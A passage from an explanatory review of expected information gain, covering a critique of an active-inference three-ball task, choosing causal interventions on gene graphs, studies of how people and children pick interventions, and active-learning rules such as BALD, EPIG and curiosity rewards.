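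In the three-ball task, it would leave a small part of the gain. Suppose two equally probable rules remain and disagree about whether "red" is correct. Each rule's table has a count of 1 for the outcome it predicts and 1/32 for the other. Either result would make one rule about 97% probable, so the expected gain over models is 0.804 bits.

The shortcut uses the blended table's prediction. If the agent has not visited this cell, the table still gives "correct" a probability of about 34%, even though the 79 eliminated rules no longer matter. Adding 0.34 of a correct result and 0.66 of an incorrect one moves the two rules from 50–50 to about 35–65. The computed gain is 0.062 bits, a thirteenth of the proper value.

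In this example, the shortcut still ranks the answers correctly and gives zero where the two rules agree, as it should. But the size of the gain matters too, because the agent adds it to the other gains. A new cell has a gain over parameters of 0.42 bits whether or not the rules disagree about it, so an extra 0.062 bits will mostly break ties.

The size of the gain matters even more if the agent picks its moves at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score, as in Friston and colleagues' equations. With no further scaling, an advantage of 0.062 bits would raise the odds of choosing the more informative answer by only 4%, while the correct 0.804 bits would raise them by 75%. If the simulations followed the printed equation, the 64 games used a much weaker version of the gain over models than the one in the definition, and the results may understate the value of that gain.

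### A wrong rule at trial six

In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule at trial six. Friston and colleagues compare this to the tendency of people with schizophrenia to jump to conclusions, and suggest using the task in research on the condition. They expect such errors to be relatively rare when the threshold is high enough.

One error in 64 games is far too many for this threshold. If the agent's probabilities were accurate, a rule that passed 16 nats would be wrong less than one time in 8.9 million. It is much more likely that the agent's calculation sometimes overstated the evidence than that this error was extraordinary bad luck.

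One possible cause is the way the agent records results when it has not seen all the balls. Suppose it has seen a red ball in the centre and a green one on the right but has not looked left. It answers "red" and is correct. This result was certain if the rule is "always the centre ball", but had only a one-in-three chance if the rule is "always the left ball", because the left ball could be any colour. The result therefore favours "centre" by about 3 to 1.

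The agent has to record the result in its table without knowing which cell it belongs to. Its blended beliefs now give the left ball a probability of about one half of being red and about a quarter each of being green or blue, so it adds half a count to the cell for a red left ball and a quarter to each of the other two.

Under "always the left ball", a correct "red" should almost never occur in those other two cells. The quarter counts there therefore weigh heavily against the rule, even though the actual result was fully compatible with it. With counts of 1 and 1/32 for each rule, the agent now favours "centre" by about 80 to 1. Four such results in different cells would give odds of nearly 40 million to 1, past the threshold, although the correct odds are below 100 to 1.

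The agent can avoid this error if it looks at the left ball before the trial ends and then corrects its record. Friston and colleagues note that the task requires some revision of earlier beliefs like this, but say it is sometimes simpler to omit the backward step that performs it. They do not link including or omitting that step to the error at trial six. Raising the threshold would delay such commitments without correcting the record. It would be better to update the probability of each rule directly, averaging over the colours of the balls the agent has not seen.

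### Comparisons with other methods

Friston and colleagues compare only versions of the same agent, so their results don't show whether another method would have found the rule faster. They discuss reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take, but did not run such an agent. They estimate that if all the balls were visible, 500 trials would give at least a 99% chance of seeing all 108 combinations of ball colours and responses. But their formula gives the chance of seeing one particular combination. If the combinations occur at random, the chance of seeing all 108 is about 36%.

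The most useful comparison would be with an agent that keeps all 81 rules separate. Once it has seen the balls, it adds up the probabilities of the rules that make each answer correct and picks the answer whose total is closest to one half. That choice has the highest total gain because the agent is uncertain only about which rule is correct. Looking at the balls would take more computation, but 27 sets of colours and 81 rules make only 2,187 combinations.

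Friston and colleagues use the blended table to avoid maintaining several models at once, which could matter a great deal when there are millions of rules. With only 81 rules, it would be practical to run both agents on the same games and measure how many extra trials the approximation requires.

Larger problems would also need a way to plan with the new gain. Waldeck's message-passing planner, which restored the gain over parameters, worked with a single known structure. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) calls it an open question how to build the choice between models into this kind of planner. He favours active inference as a basis for robots, but says that most of its claimed engineering advantages have so far appeared only in small-scale experiments.

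## What do experiments on cause and effect show?

In the three-ball task, the agent chose where to look but could not change a ball's colour. Many experimenters can change what they study. For example, a biologist can switch off a gene and see which other genes respond. Setting a variable to a value is called an intervention, and it can reveal causes that watching alone can't.

Here the model is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. The parameters describe the strength or shape of each effect. Agents that choose interventions by expected information gain usually learn the graph faster than agents that intervene at random, though sometimes only slightly. The clearest recent improvement comes from choosing interventions to answer one specific causal question, rather than to learn the whole graph or all its parameters.

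### Three genes

Suppose a biologist measures three genes, A, B and C, each of which is on half the time. A and B are in the same state 90% of the time, and so are B and C. Three graphs could explain this:

- the chain, A → B → C
- the reverse chain, C → B → A
- the fork, in which B causes both A and C

Under all three graphs, A and C tend to match, but once the biologist knows the state of B, the state of A doesn't help predict C. Any given combination of on and off states is equally probable under all three graphs, so observation alone can't change the graphs' relative probabilities. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent.

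A fourth graph, in which A and C both cause B, differs from the others because A and C are independent until the biologist knows the state of B. The biologist can therefore distinguish this graph by watching. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Murphy (2001), in *Active Learning of Causal Bayes Net Structure*, gives the general rule that two graphs are equivalent if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them.

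If the biologist forces B on, its usual causes no longer affect it. This removes every arrow into B but leaves the arrows out of B intact, so the three graphs now make different predictions.

| Graph | Chance that A is on | Chance that C is on |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 50% | 90% |
| Reverse chain | 90% | 50% |
| Fork | 90% | 90% |

If the graphs are equally likely at first, there are 1.585 bits of uncertainty about which is right. Watching the genes without intervening doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Forcing B on once has an expected gain over models of 0.268 bits. Forcing A on has an expected gain of only 0.125 bits, because the other genes wouldn't respond under either the reverse chain or the fork.

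The tie between equivalent graphs depends on the agent's assumptions. With carelessly chosen priors on the strengths, passive data can favour one equivalent graph for no good reason. Murphy and Herlau (2022, *Active learning of causal probability trees*) therefore use priors under which passive data always support equivalent graphs equally. Other assumptions let an agent infer causes from passive data. Toth, Lorch and colleagues (2022), in *Active Bayesian Causal Inference*, assume that every effect is a smooth function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. If that is true and the functions aren't linear, enough passive data will almost always identify the graph. But such assumptions are often hard to check, and an agent that relies on a false one may settle on the wrong graph.

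### Direction and strength

The intervention that best reveals which way an arrow points can be a poor way to measure the arrow's strength. Suppose gene A has three levels of activity and gene B is either on or off. The biologist has watched both for a while and has these Dirichlet counts:

| Level of A | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 38 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 |
| High | 38 | 2 |

The two genes are clearly related, but A → B and B → A are equally likely. The biologist can set A to any level and see whether B is on. If A causes B, the counts for that level predict the result. If B causes A, setting A has no effect on B, which will be on half the time. The gains are in bits.

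| Set A to | Chance of B on if A → B | Chance of B on if B → A | Gain over models | Gain over parameters | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.013 | 0.218 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| High | 95% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.013 | 0.218 |

To find the direction, the biologist should set A to low or high. The effect at those levels is already well known, so the two graphs make clearly different predictions. To measure the effect of A more precisely, the biologist should choose the medium level, which is rare in the passive data. That experiment gives no information about the direction.

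The choice of which gene to set matters too. If A causes B, forcing B on or off can reveal the direction, because A won't respond. But it can't measure how strongly A affects B, because B no longer depends on A during the intervention. For the same reason, Murphy's agent doesn't use a value it set to update its beliefs about how that variable normally behaves.

Herlau derives a simple rule for finding the causal direction between two variables, A and B. For each value of A, the agent compares the distribution of B when A naturally has that value with the overall distribution of B. It then sets A to the value for which the two distributions differ most. Herlau measures the difference by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, as Box and Hill did in 1967 to compare two models. Both scores can become very large when an estimated probability is close to zero, so Herlau adds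 one or two to every count.

### Searching over graphs

Tong and Koller treated learning about parameters and learning about models in separate papers. In *Active Learning for Parameter Estimation in Bayesian Networks* (2000), they chose data to estimate the probabilities in a network. In a 2001 paper, they chose interventions to find the network's graph, a problem Murphy worked on at the same time.

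The main difficulty was the number of possible graphs, which Murphy gives as 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten. An agent can't score them all, so Murphy's agent sampled plausible graphs and chose the intervention with the highest expected information gain about models, averaging over the unknown strengths.

Tong and Koller use a slightly different score. For each pair of variables, their agent computes its uncertainty about whether an arrow points one way, points the other way or is absent. It adds these uncertainties and picks the intervention it expects to reduce the total most. The sum doesn't account for dependence between arrows, so it can exceed the uncertainty about the whole graph. With the three genes, for example, the agent has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about each of the two arrows, or 1.837 bits in all, but only 1.585 bits about the graph.

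Murphy tested an agent that chose actions by expected information gain about models, on networks of 5, 8 and 12 variables. The agent could set up to two variables at once. On the two smaller networks, it found the arrows faster than an agent that intervened at random, which was faster than one that only watched. On the largest network, it did no better than the random agent, and Murphy suspected that it had not sampled for long enough. The results are averages over only five or ten runs.

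Murphy also measured how well each agent predicted new data from the 8-variable network. At first, the agent that only watched was slightly better at predicting what the network would do when left alone, although its graph was wrong. The agents that had intervened were better at predicting the results of interventions, and their advantage grew with the number of variables set. Learning the right graph is therefore most useful to someone who plans to act on the system.

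Herlau compared the log-odds rule with Tong and Koller's score on a collection of real cause-and-effect pairs. The table shows the average number of interventions each method needed.

| Passive observations at the start | Herlau's rule | Tong and Koller's score | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.4 | 27.9 | 30.6 |
| 100 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 15.1 | 25.2 | 25.5 |

In a simulated two-variable problem, Herlau's rule needed about 40% fewer interventions than random choice, while Tong and Koller's score was barely better than random. The second result is strange, and Herlau also found it surprising. With two variables there is only one arrow, so uncertainty about the arrow is the same as uncertainty about the graph, and Tong and Koller's score should be equivalent to the exact gain over models. A rule based on log odds may reach high confidence sooner, since it keeps rewarding strong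 evidence when the agent is already fairly sure. But this seems unlikely to explain why Tong and Koller's score did so badly, and the comparison should not count as good evidence against the exact gain.

Always picking the most informative next intervention can require exponentially more interventions than the best strategy. In *Sample Efficient Active Learning of Causal Trees*, Greenewald, Katz and colleagues (2019) proved this for tree-shaped graphs, in a setting where observations are easy to get and interventions are hard to carry out. They proposed an alternative that uses the tree's shape to choose interventions.

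### Aiming at the graph, the mechanisms or one question

Toth and colleagues let the agent choose interventions for whatever causal question it has. They write the answer as a function of the graph and its mechanisms, and the agent picks the intervention with the highest expected information gain about that answer:

- If the question is which graph is right, the score is the gain over models.
- If it is the graph and all its mechanisms, the score is the total gain.
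- If it is what will happen to one variable when someone sets another, learning about the rest of the system counts only if it helps to answer that.

The first experiment tested the graph score and the total gain on simulated systems of 20 variables. Each agent began with 50 passive observations and received five new observations from every intervention. For comparison, one agent only watched, one picked a variable at random and set it to 0, and one picked both the variable and its value at random. The experiment consisted of 15 runs on five different systems.

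The agents using either score found the graph faster than all three comparison agents, and the one using the graph score was the fastest. The agents also had to predict the results of setting each variable. On this task, the graph score was clearly better than random interventions, but the total gain was only marginally better. This is odd because the total gain includes information about the mechanisms, which also affect these predictions. Perhaps the total gain rewarded the agent for learning details that hardly change the predictions, or perhaps its estimates were less accurate.

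The comparison agent that set everything to 0 did much worse than the one that also varied the value. When a variable is usually close to 0, setting it to 0 hardly disturbs the system. Toth and colleagues call the first agent a weak baseline and note that earlier work used it, so some earlier comparisons may have exaggerated the benefit of choosing interventions carefully.

In the second test, the agents had to estimate what happens to one variable, X₅, when another, X₃, is set to a value between 2 and 5. They began with only five passive observations and did not know the graph, which was the same in all 30 runs. The agent that chose experiments using the score aimed at this question answered most accurately, and the one using the total gain came second. The first agent also did best when setting X₃ was not allowed, although it needed about ten experiments to pull clearly ahead. This restriction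 is common in practice, for example when setting the variable of interest would be unethical or impossible.

Toth and colleagues conclude that the total gain is a reasonable choice if nobody yet knows what the question will be. Once the question is known, choosing actions to answer it is more efficient.

### Choosing the value as well as the variable

An intervention requires choosing a variable and the value to set it to, such as a drug and its dose. Many earlier methods chose only the variable and set it to a fixed value such as 0. The CBED method, from *Interventions, Where and How?* (Tigas, Annadani and colleagues, 2022), chooses both by the total gain. For each variable, it estimates the gain from several values, fits a curve to these estimates, and uses the curve to decide which value to try next. It then compares the best values for the different variables.

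Tigas and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems of 50 variables with curved relationships, over 100 runs. It recovered the causal relationships faster than random interventions and an earlier method that chose only which variable to set. Choosing the value by expected gain also worked better than always using 0, and drawing the value from the passive data was the worst of the three options. They suggest that common values are less informative because the agent is already fairly sure what happens at those values. The medium level of gene A was a good choice for measuring strength because it was rare in the passive data.

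Laboratories often plan experiments in batches. Repeating the single best intervention throughout a batch worked badly. Choosing interventions one by one worked much better, because each choice could take account of the earlier ones. Sampling interventions at random, giving higher probability to those with higher estimated gain, worked about as well and took 24 seconds to plan a batch instead of 285.

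The results were weaker on simulated gene networks from the DREAM benchmark, a set of tests for programs that reconstruct such networks. An intervention always meant switching off one gene, so the agent had no value to choose. The method was significantly better than random choice on two networks of *E. coli* genes, but random choice remained competitive on the other networks. These results come from only six runs.

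Tigas and colleagues assume that the graph is sparse, and their test graphs have about one arrow per variable. They argue that choosing interventions carefully helps most with sparse graphs, because fewer interventions are informative and a random choice is more likely to be wasted. Like Toth and colleagues, they also assume that there are no hidden common causes. If an unmeasured gene controlled both A and B, none of the candidate graphs would be right.

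### Policies trained in advance

These agents have to update their beliefs about the graph before every intervention. Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a policy in advance, as in Deep Adaptive Design. Their policy, CAASL, chooses which variable to intervene on and what value to set it to.

During training, a second network predicts the graph from the data. The policy receives a reward each time an intervention makes the prediction more accurate. Accuracy is the number of correct entries in a table that lists every possible arrow as present or absent. Annadani and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to a lower bound on the information gain about models. They don't directly reward the policy for learning the strengths of the arrows.

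On 100 new systems of ten variables, the policy had 50 passive observations and ten interventions. Its final score was close to 76, compared with about 72 for random interventions. The table has 100 entries, and the graphs had about three arrows per variable, so a table with no arrows would get about 70 entries right. The policy's advantage is statistically clear, but both methods left much of the graph unknown.

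In one illustrated run, the policy mostly set variables that affected other variables. It once set the only variable that affected no others, which cut all the direct effects in that system, and it never chose that variable again.

The policy still did better than random choice when the new systems had different kinds of graphs, mechanisms or noise from those in training. Its relative advantage shrank as the number of variables rose to 30. On simulated single-cell gene activity data with about 74% of the measurements missing, the policy overtook random choice only after five interventions. On gene networks larger than those it had trained on, it did no better than random choice.

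### Asking one question at a time

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning*, combined the ideas of Toth and colleagues with those of Annadani and colleagues. They trained a policy to choose a series of interventions that reveals as much as possible about one causal question. A second network, trained at the same time, turns the data into a probability distribution over answers. The training score is a lower bound on the information gained about the answer.

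The first test had six variables and a known graph, so only the strengths of the arrows were uncertain. The question was what would happen to X₅ and X₆ if someone set X₃ to 10. The best variables to set were X₁ and X₂ when single interventions were scored by expected information gain about the parameters, but X₃ and X₂ when they were scored by expected information gain about the answer to that question.

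They then trained one policy for each purpose. The policy aimed at parameters learned more about them but answered the question substantially less accurately, because it used some of its experiments to learn about arrows that had little to do with X₅ or X₆. Adding the two kinds of gain together would not fix this, because the total still gives a bit of information about an irrelevant arrow the same weight as a bit about a relevant one.

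In the next tests, the policies had no access to the causal graph. Each system had ten variables with nonlinear relationships, and the policies had ten rounds of interventions. A policy designed to find the graph did that well, but a policy designed to answer the causal question gave much better answers to it. On a simulated network of *E. coli* genes, the methods performed similarly for the first three rounds, and then the policy designed to answer the question did much better.

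The advantage depends on whether answering the question takes different experiments from finding the graph. In another *E. coli* network, the advantage was smaller, probably because setting one gene was useful for both. Random interventions also did well there.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their method to find the graph, so they could compare it with earlier methods. In ten runs on simulated systems of 30 variables with straight-line relationships, it beat CAASL, two versions of CBED and random interventions on every measure. With curved relationships, its results were similar to or better than those of one version of CBED and random interventions, but the margins were smaller.

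For these comparisons, Zhang and colleagues trained a new network for each method to infer the graph. Random interventions paired with a newly trained network were competitive with earlier methods that used their original inference procedures. Some of the differences in earlier papers may therefore reflect how well each method interpreted its data more than which interventions it chose. Kerrigan and colleagues raised the same concern when they compared experimental design methods.

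Training took about 7 hours on one graphics processor for ten variables and 40 hours for thirty. After that, choosing each intervention takes less than a second. But the policy is specific to the question it was trained to answer, and it can do badly if the real system is very different from those it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested moderate changes in the noise and in the number of arrows, and the policy kept its advantage. They have not yet tested it on data from real interventions. None of the trained policies or 2022 methods described here has been shown to have an advantage in a working laboratory.

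### Measuring the strengths alone

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) deals only with estimating mechanisms, not with the more common problem of finding the causal graph. The system uses direct preference optimization to train a policy on comparisons between pairs of candidate interventions. Without being told which variables to set, the policy learned to aim 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of colliders.

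This choice makes sense because when two causes usually rise and fall together, passive data can't show how much each contributes to their shared effect. Setting one cause breaks the connection, so the experimenter can see its separate contribution.

An agent that wanted only to learn the graph would often save its interventions for arrows like those in the chain and the fork. When a collider's two causes have no arrow between them, observation alone can reveal that both arrows point into the collider, so intervening on the causes helps measure those arrows but isn't needed to find their direction. The 99.8% figure thus fits the conflict in the example of genes A and B, although *Active Causal Experimentalist* was not designed to compare learning the graph with measuring its arrows.

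### How people choose interventions

Psychologists have used expected information gain about models to study how people learn about causes. In *Strategies to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2015) compared it with positive testing, a simpler strategy in which people try to confirm one hypothesis at a time.

The two strategies can recommend different interventions. Suppose two graphs of the three genes are equally likely. In one, A causes B and B causes C. In the other, A causes both B and C. Each gene still matches its cause 90% of the time. Someone who wants to confirm either graph might turn on A, since both graphs predict that B and C will probably turn on too. The results would look similar under either graph, so the expected information gain about models is only 0.053 bits. Turning on B has an expected gain of 0.266 bits, because C should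 respond under the first graph but not under the second.

Positive testing does no harm in some other problems. When the task is to tell the chain from the fork in the earlier example, turning on either A or B gains 0.147 bits, while turning on C gains nothing. A person could therefore choose A or B for the wrong reason and still learn as much as possible. To find out which strategy people use, an experiment needs problems in which the strategies lead to different choices.

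Coenen and colleagues found that a mixture of information gain and positive testing described individual choices best. In their second experiment, people relied more on information gain after positive testing had worked badly for them. In the third, time pressure made people rely more on positive testing, the simpler strategy. So people seem able to choose interventions that separate hypotheses, but they don't always do so.

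In *Mechanisms of active causal learning*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink let people choose a series of interventions on systems whose causes worked only some of the time, and paid them according to how well they learned the causal graph. Researchers can use this design to study both how people choose interventions and how they update their beliefs afterwards. The two are hard to separate because an intervention's expected information gain depends on the person's current beliefs. Someone who has forgotten an earlier result may repeat an intervention that would be useless to a perfect learner but is informative given what the person remembers.

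Work on children shows that the best strategy depends on the problem. Science teachers usually tell children to change one thing at a time. Suppose a machine has six switches and turns on if any working switch is on. If exactly one switch works, testing three at once gains 1 bit, while testing one gains 0.650 bits. If exactly one switch is broken, testing one still gains 0.650 bits, but testing two or more at once gains nothing, because the machine always turns on.

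*Children's failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making* compares children's tests with the most informative ones in problems of both kinds. It also simulates learners who always test one switch, always test half of them or choose at random. As the title suggests, a child who changes several switches at once may have chosen well for a problem where few switches work.

*Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* points out that earlier models of how people choose interventions dealt with which variables cause which, but not with the form of the relationship, such as whether one cause is enough or two have to act together. Evidence that people sometimes maximise the gain over models therefore doesn't show how they would trade it against the gain over parameters. A direct test would need a problem like that of genes A and B, in which one setting reveals the direction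 and another reveals the strength.

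## How does information gain compare with other rules for choosing what to observe?

Positive testing is one alternative to expected information gain. Machine learning and engineering have produced many others, most of which take less computation. The table applies nine of them to the four earlier tests: A reports the model, B reports the parameter, C is a noiseless test whose result depends on both, and D is a fair coin. Where a rule needs numbers, the two results count as 0 and 1. The rows have different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

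| Rule | Score | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | Bits about the model and parameter | 0.531 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0 |
| Least predictable result | Entropy of the result, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 1 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | Expected squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | Expected fall in that error on a repeat | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Committee vote | Entropy of four models' votes, in bits | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 0 |
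| Committee variance | Variance of the four predictions | 0.160 | 0.203 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Gain about a chosen prediction | Bits about the next result of test A | 0.320 | 0 | 0.172 | 0 |
| Expected error reduction | Fall in the chance of naming the wrong model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Parameter variance | Average fall in the parameter's variance | 0 | 0.203 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Gap between models | Squared difference in their predictions | 0.64 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

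Only learning progress ranks the tests in the same order as total information gain. The first two alternatives give the coin a top score, and the rest differ mainly in which unknown they count.

### The least predictable result

In active learning, a program chooses the examples it learns from, usually by picking images or texts from a large pool for a person to label. According to *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026), the most common approach is uncertainty sampling, which means asking for the label that the program finds hardest to predict. There are three usual measures:

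- entropy, H[p(y | a)], where higher is more uncertain
- least confidence, which is one minus the probability of the likeliest label
- margin, the gap between the two likeliest labels, where smaller is more uncertain

Entropy, margin and least confidence give the same ranking when there are two possible labels, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose one photo has a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, while another has a 50% chance of showing a cat, 25% a dog and 25% a fox. Entropy rates the second photo as more uncertain (1.5 bits against 1), margin rates the first as more uncertain, and least confidence rates them equal.

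Each measure needs only one prediction per candidate, but none subtracts noise, so the coin ties with A and B and scores higher than C. Moffat and colleagues' simplification showed that the rule matches information gain if the noise is the same for every action. Van Sloun considers this a reasonable assumption for many instruments, including the ultrasound scanner. The scanner can then score a pulse by ½ log |Σ|, where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the predicted echoes.

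That formula treats the predicted echoes as a single bell curve, which can exaggerate the gain. If two equally likely anatomies would give readings that differ by 20 times the standard deviation of the noise, one reading provides 1 bit, but the formula gives 3.3 bits. van Sloun argues that this kind of bias may suit medicine, because it leads the scanner to separate two very different possibilities. But that is a reason to care more about some distinctions than others, and it would be clearer to state it as a preference.

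Noise varies much more across people's answers to questions than across an instrument's readings. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) used expected information gain to choose a language model's questions in Twenty Questions. The language model lists people who fit the answers so far and proposes questions. For each question, the program estimates how uncertain the answer is overall and how uncertain it would be if the person being guessed were known.

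One question in their illustration is whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer has 0.89 bits of uncertainty, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the program knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is an artist has only 0.56 bits of uncertainty but a gain of 0.15 bits. Uncertainty sampling would choose the question about metal over the one about being an artist, even though its gain is smaller.

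On average, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points over asking the language model for its next question. It more than doubled the success rate in over half of the set-ups and lowered it in none. Information gain doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the program also checks every listed person against the earlier answers. Without that check, even GPT-4o often proposed people whom those answers had ruled out.

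### Curiosity and noise

Agents that learn from reward face a similar problem when reward is rare, for instance when it comes only at the exit of a maze. Programmers often add a second reward for exploring. The simplest version is the squared error of the agent's prediction of what it will see next:

curiosity reward = (observation − prediction)²

The agent makes the prediction anyway, so calculating this reward takes almost no extra computation. But if the maze contains a television showing static, the agent can never predict the next image and may keep watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces this "noisy-TV problem" back to 1991 and describes it as still open.

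One earlier remedy is to predict the size of the noise as well and subtract it from the squared error. This resembles the second form of expected information gain. But the agent has to learn which errors are noise, and until it does, it still seeks out the static.

Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress:

reward = expected log error before the last update − log error now

If the agent's error at a door falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. At the television, the error stays the same, so the average reward is zero. Comparing the new model directly with the old one on a single observation could give a negative reward even when the agent had learned something. The method therefore uses a second network, trained to predict the old model's average error, which adds computation.

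The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is at least proportional to the information gained about the parameters, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. It calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that an action with a larger reward provides more information. In the experiments, an agent using this reward explored more of a noisy 3D maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using earlier curiosity rewards.

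An agent that uses learning progress also has to visit a place and update its model before it can tell whether the visit was worthwhile. With expected information gain, the agent can score a place it has never visited, but only if it has a model of what it might find there.

### Committees and BALD

Query by committee, a method from the early 1990s, measures disagreement instead of uncertainty. The program trains several models that all fit the data so far and asks for the label they disagree about most. For the four tests, the committee could have one member for each of the four possibilities. The members would split two against two on tests A and B, and three against one on test C. Every member gives the coin 50–50 odds, so they don't disagree about it as long as they all break the tie the same way.

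Counting votes ignores how confident each member is, so tests A and B tie even though B is more accurate. Using the variance of the members' predicted probabilities fixes this, and Hou and colleagues include a curiosity reward of this kind in their comparisons. But variance ranks B above C because it scores a result that is certain only slightly higher than one that is 95% sure.

A third option is to measure how far each member's probabilities diverge from the committee's average. If the committee has one member for every possibility, and each member is weighted by its probability, the weighted average of these divergences equals the total gain. A smaller committee can only approximate it, and each added member is another model to train and store.

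BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, replaces the committee with the whole posterior over parameters. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the name, although MacKay had proposed the same score in 1992. For an input x with label y, it is

BALD(x) = H[p(y | x)] − average over θ of H[p(y | x, θ)]

BALD is the second form of expected information gain, with the parameters θ as the unknown. In a neural network, θ usually means all the weights, and there is no separate list of models. If an agent treated the four possibilities as values of a single parameter, BALD would equal the total gain, and test C would score highest. If the agent instead applied BALD within each model, it would equal the gain over parameters, and test B would score highest.

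Scoring one input takes one prediction for each sampled setting of the parameters. Retraining the network after every label takes more computation, so programs usually request labels for a batch of the highest-scoring inputs, as *BatchBALD* (2019) explains. Adding up the inputs' separate scores counts shared information more than once. For example, the separate scores for two uses of the 90% circuit tester add up to 1.062 bits, but the two uses together provide 0.742 bits. If a pool contains many near-copies of one image, they could fill a whole batch.

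Even without batches, the best next label isn't always part of the best series. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows that BALD equals the extra log loss expected at an input, under the model's current posterior, because of uncertainty about the parameters. BALD is therefore optimal for choosing one label in one round, but generally not over several rounds. Benchmarks also tend to measure accuracy on test data, averaged over the rounds, rather than this loss.

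### Information that improves predictions

Suppose an agent has to predict whether button presses will win. One familiar button has Dirichlet counts of (5,5) and will account for 90% of future presses. Ten new buttons have counts of (1,1) and will account for 1% each. Pressing a new button is expected to yield 0.279 bits of information about the parameters, compared with 0.069 for the familiar one. An agent using BALD would therefore press the new buttons, even though they account for few of the presses it has to predict.

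Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, to avoid this. It scores an input x by how much its label y should reveal about the label y* of another input x*, drawn at random from those the program will have to deal with later:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of { H[p(y* | x*)] − average over y of H[p(y* | x*, x, y)] }

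In the example, the familiar button scores 0.0054 bits and each new one 0.0008, so the agent presses the familiar one. The rule in the table's row for a chosen prediction works the same way. If the agent will only have to predict the next result of test A, running test B does not help, even though B has more total information gain.

The two scores can differ without limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues give the example of learning a curve when only its values between 0 and 1 matter, using a model that treats distant points on the curve as almost unrelated. Each measurement far outside that range provides half a bit of information about the curve as a whole, so a long enough series can provide any amount of information about the parameters and almost none about the values between 0 and 1.

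For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD. With K sampled parameter settings and M sampled future inputs, the computation per candidate grows with M × K instead of K. EPIG also requires an estimate of which inputs will come up later. If nothing better is available, the program can sample them from the unlabelled pool.

Expected error reduction has a similar aim and is older. In a 2001 version by Roy and McCallum, the program imagines each possible label for each candidate, updates its model, and measures how much the expected error falls:

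score(x) = expected error now − average over y of expected error after learning y

The rule works with any measure of error, so it can target exactly what the user cares about. But with a pool of 10,000 images and ten possible labels, a single choice could take 100,000 updates of the model. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that choosing by EPIG is the same as minimising the expected log loss on future inputs, and their way of estimating EPIG needs no retraining. If the error is the chance of a wrong guess, the rule also misses evidence that isn't yet strong enough to change the guess, as with the second use of the circuit tester.

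### When random choice does well

In 2023, Bickford Smith and colleagues compared BALD, EPIG and random choice on a simulated two-class task with a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points and a limit of 50 labels. Over 100 runs, BALD did far worse than random choice, and EPIG did much better than BALD. BALD selected points at the extreme edges of the pool, where there was plenty to learn about the parameters but few test points. The larger the pool, the more of these points it contained and the worse BALD did.

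Another experiment used images of handwritten digits. EPIG's lead over BALD was largest when the task was to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. The lead was smaller when the pool contained only relevant images, and the two rules performed equally well on some other standard datasets.

Random choice is a good rule for prediction when the pool resembles the inputs the program will face later, because it then picks each kind of input about as often as that kind will come up. In the button example, an agent that practised on randomly drawn future presses would press the familiar button 90% of the time. Random choice also doesn't depend on the program's estimates of its own uncertainty, which can be poor in neural networks.

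*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports the accuracies below on one classification task. In this comparison, BatchBALD scores a batch as a whole, coreset selection picks inputs that cover the pool, and BADGE picks a varied batch of inputs that would each change the network substantially.

| Rule | Accuracy with a quarter of the labels | Accuracy with all the labels |
|---|---|---|
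| Random | 53.9% | 61.9% |
| BALD | 54.4% | 62.8% |
| BatchBALD | 54.6% | 63.1% |
| Least confidence | 54.5% | 63.4% |
| Margin | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| Coreset | 54.9% | 64.0% |
| BADGE | 55.8% | 64.6% |

BALD ended less than one point above random choice, and the two simple uncertainty measures did slightly better. The reported margins of error are 0.2 to 0.8 points, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. BALD needed roughly 85% of the label budget to match random choice's final accuracy, and BADGE needed roughly 64%. Variety within a batch seems to have mattered at least as much as the score of each input.

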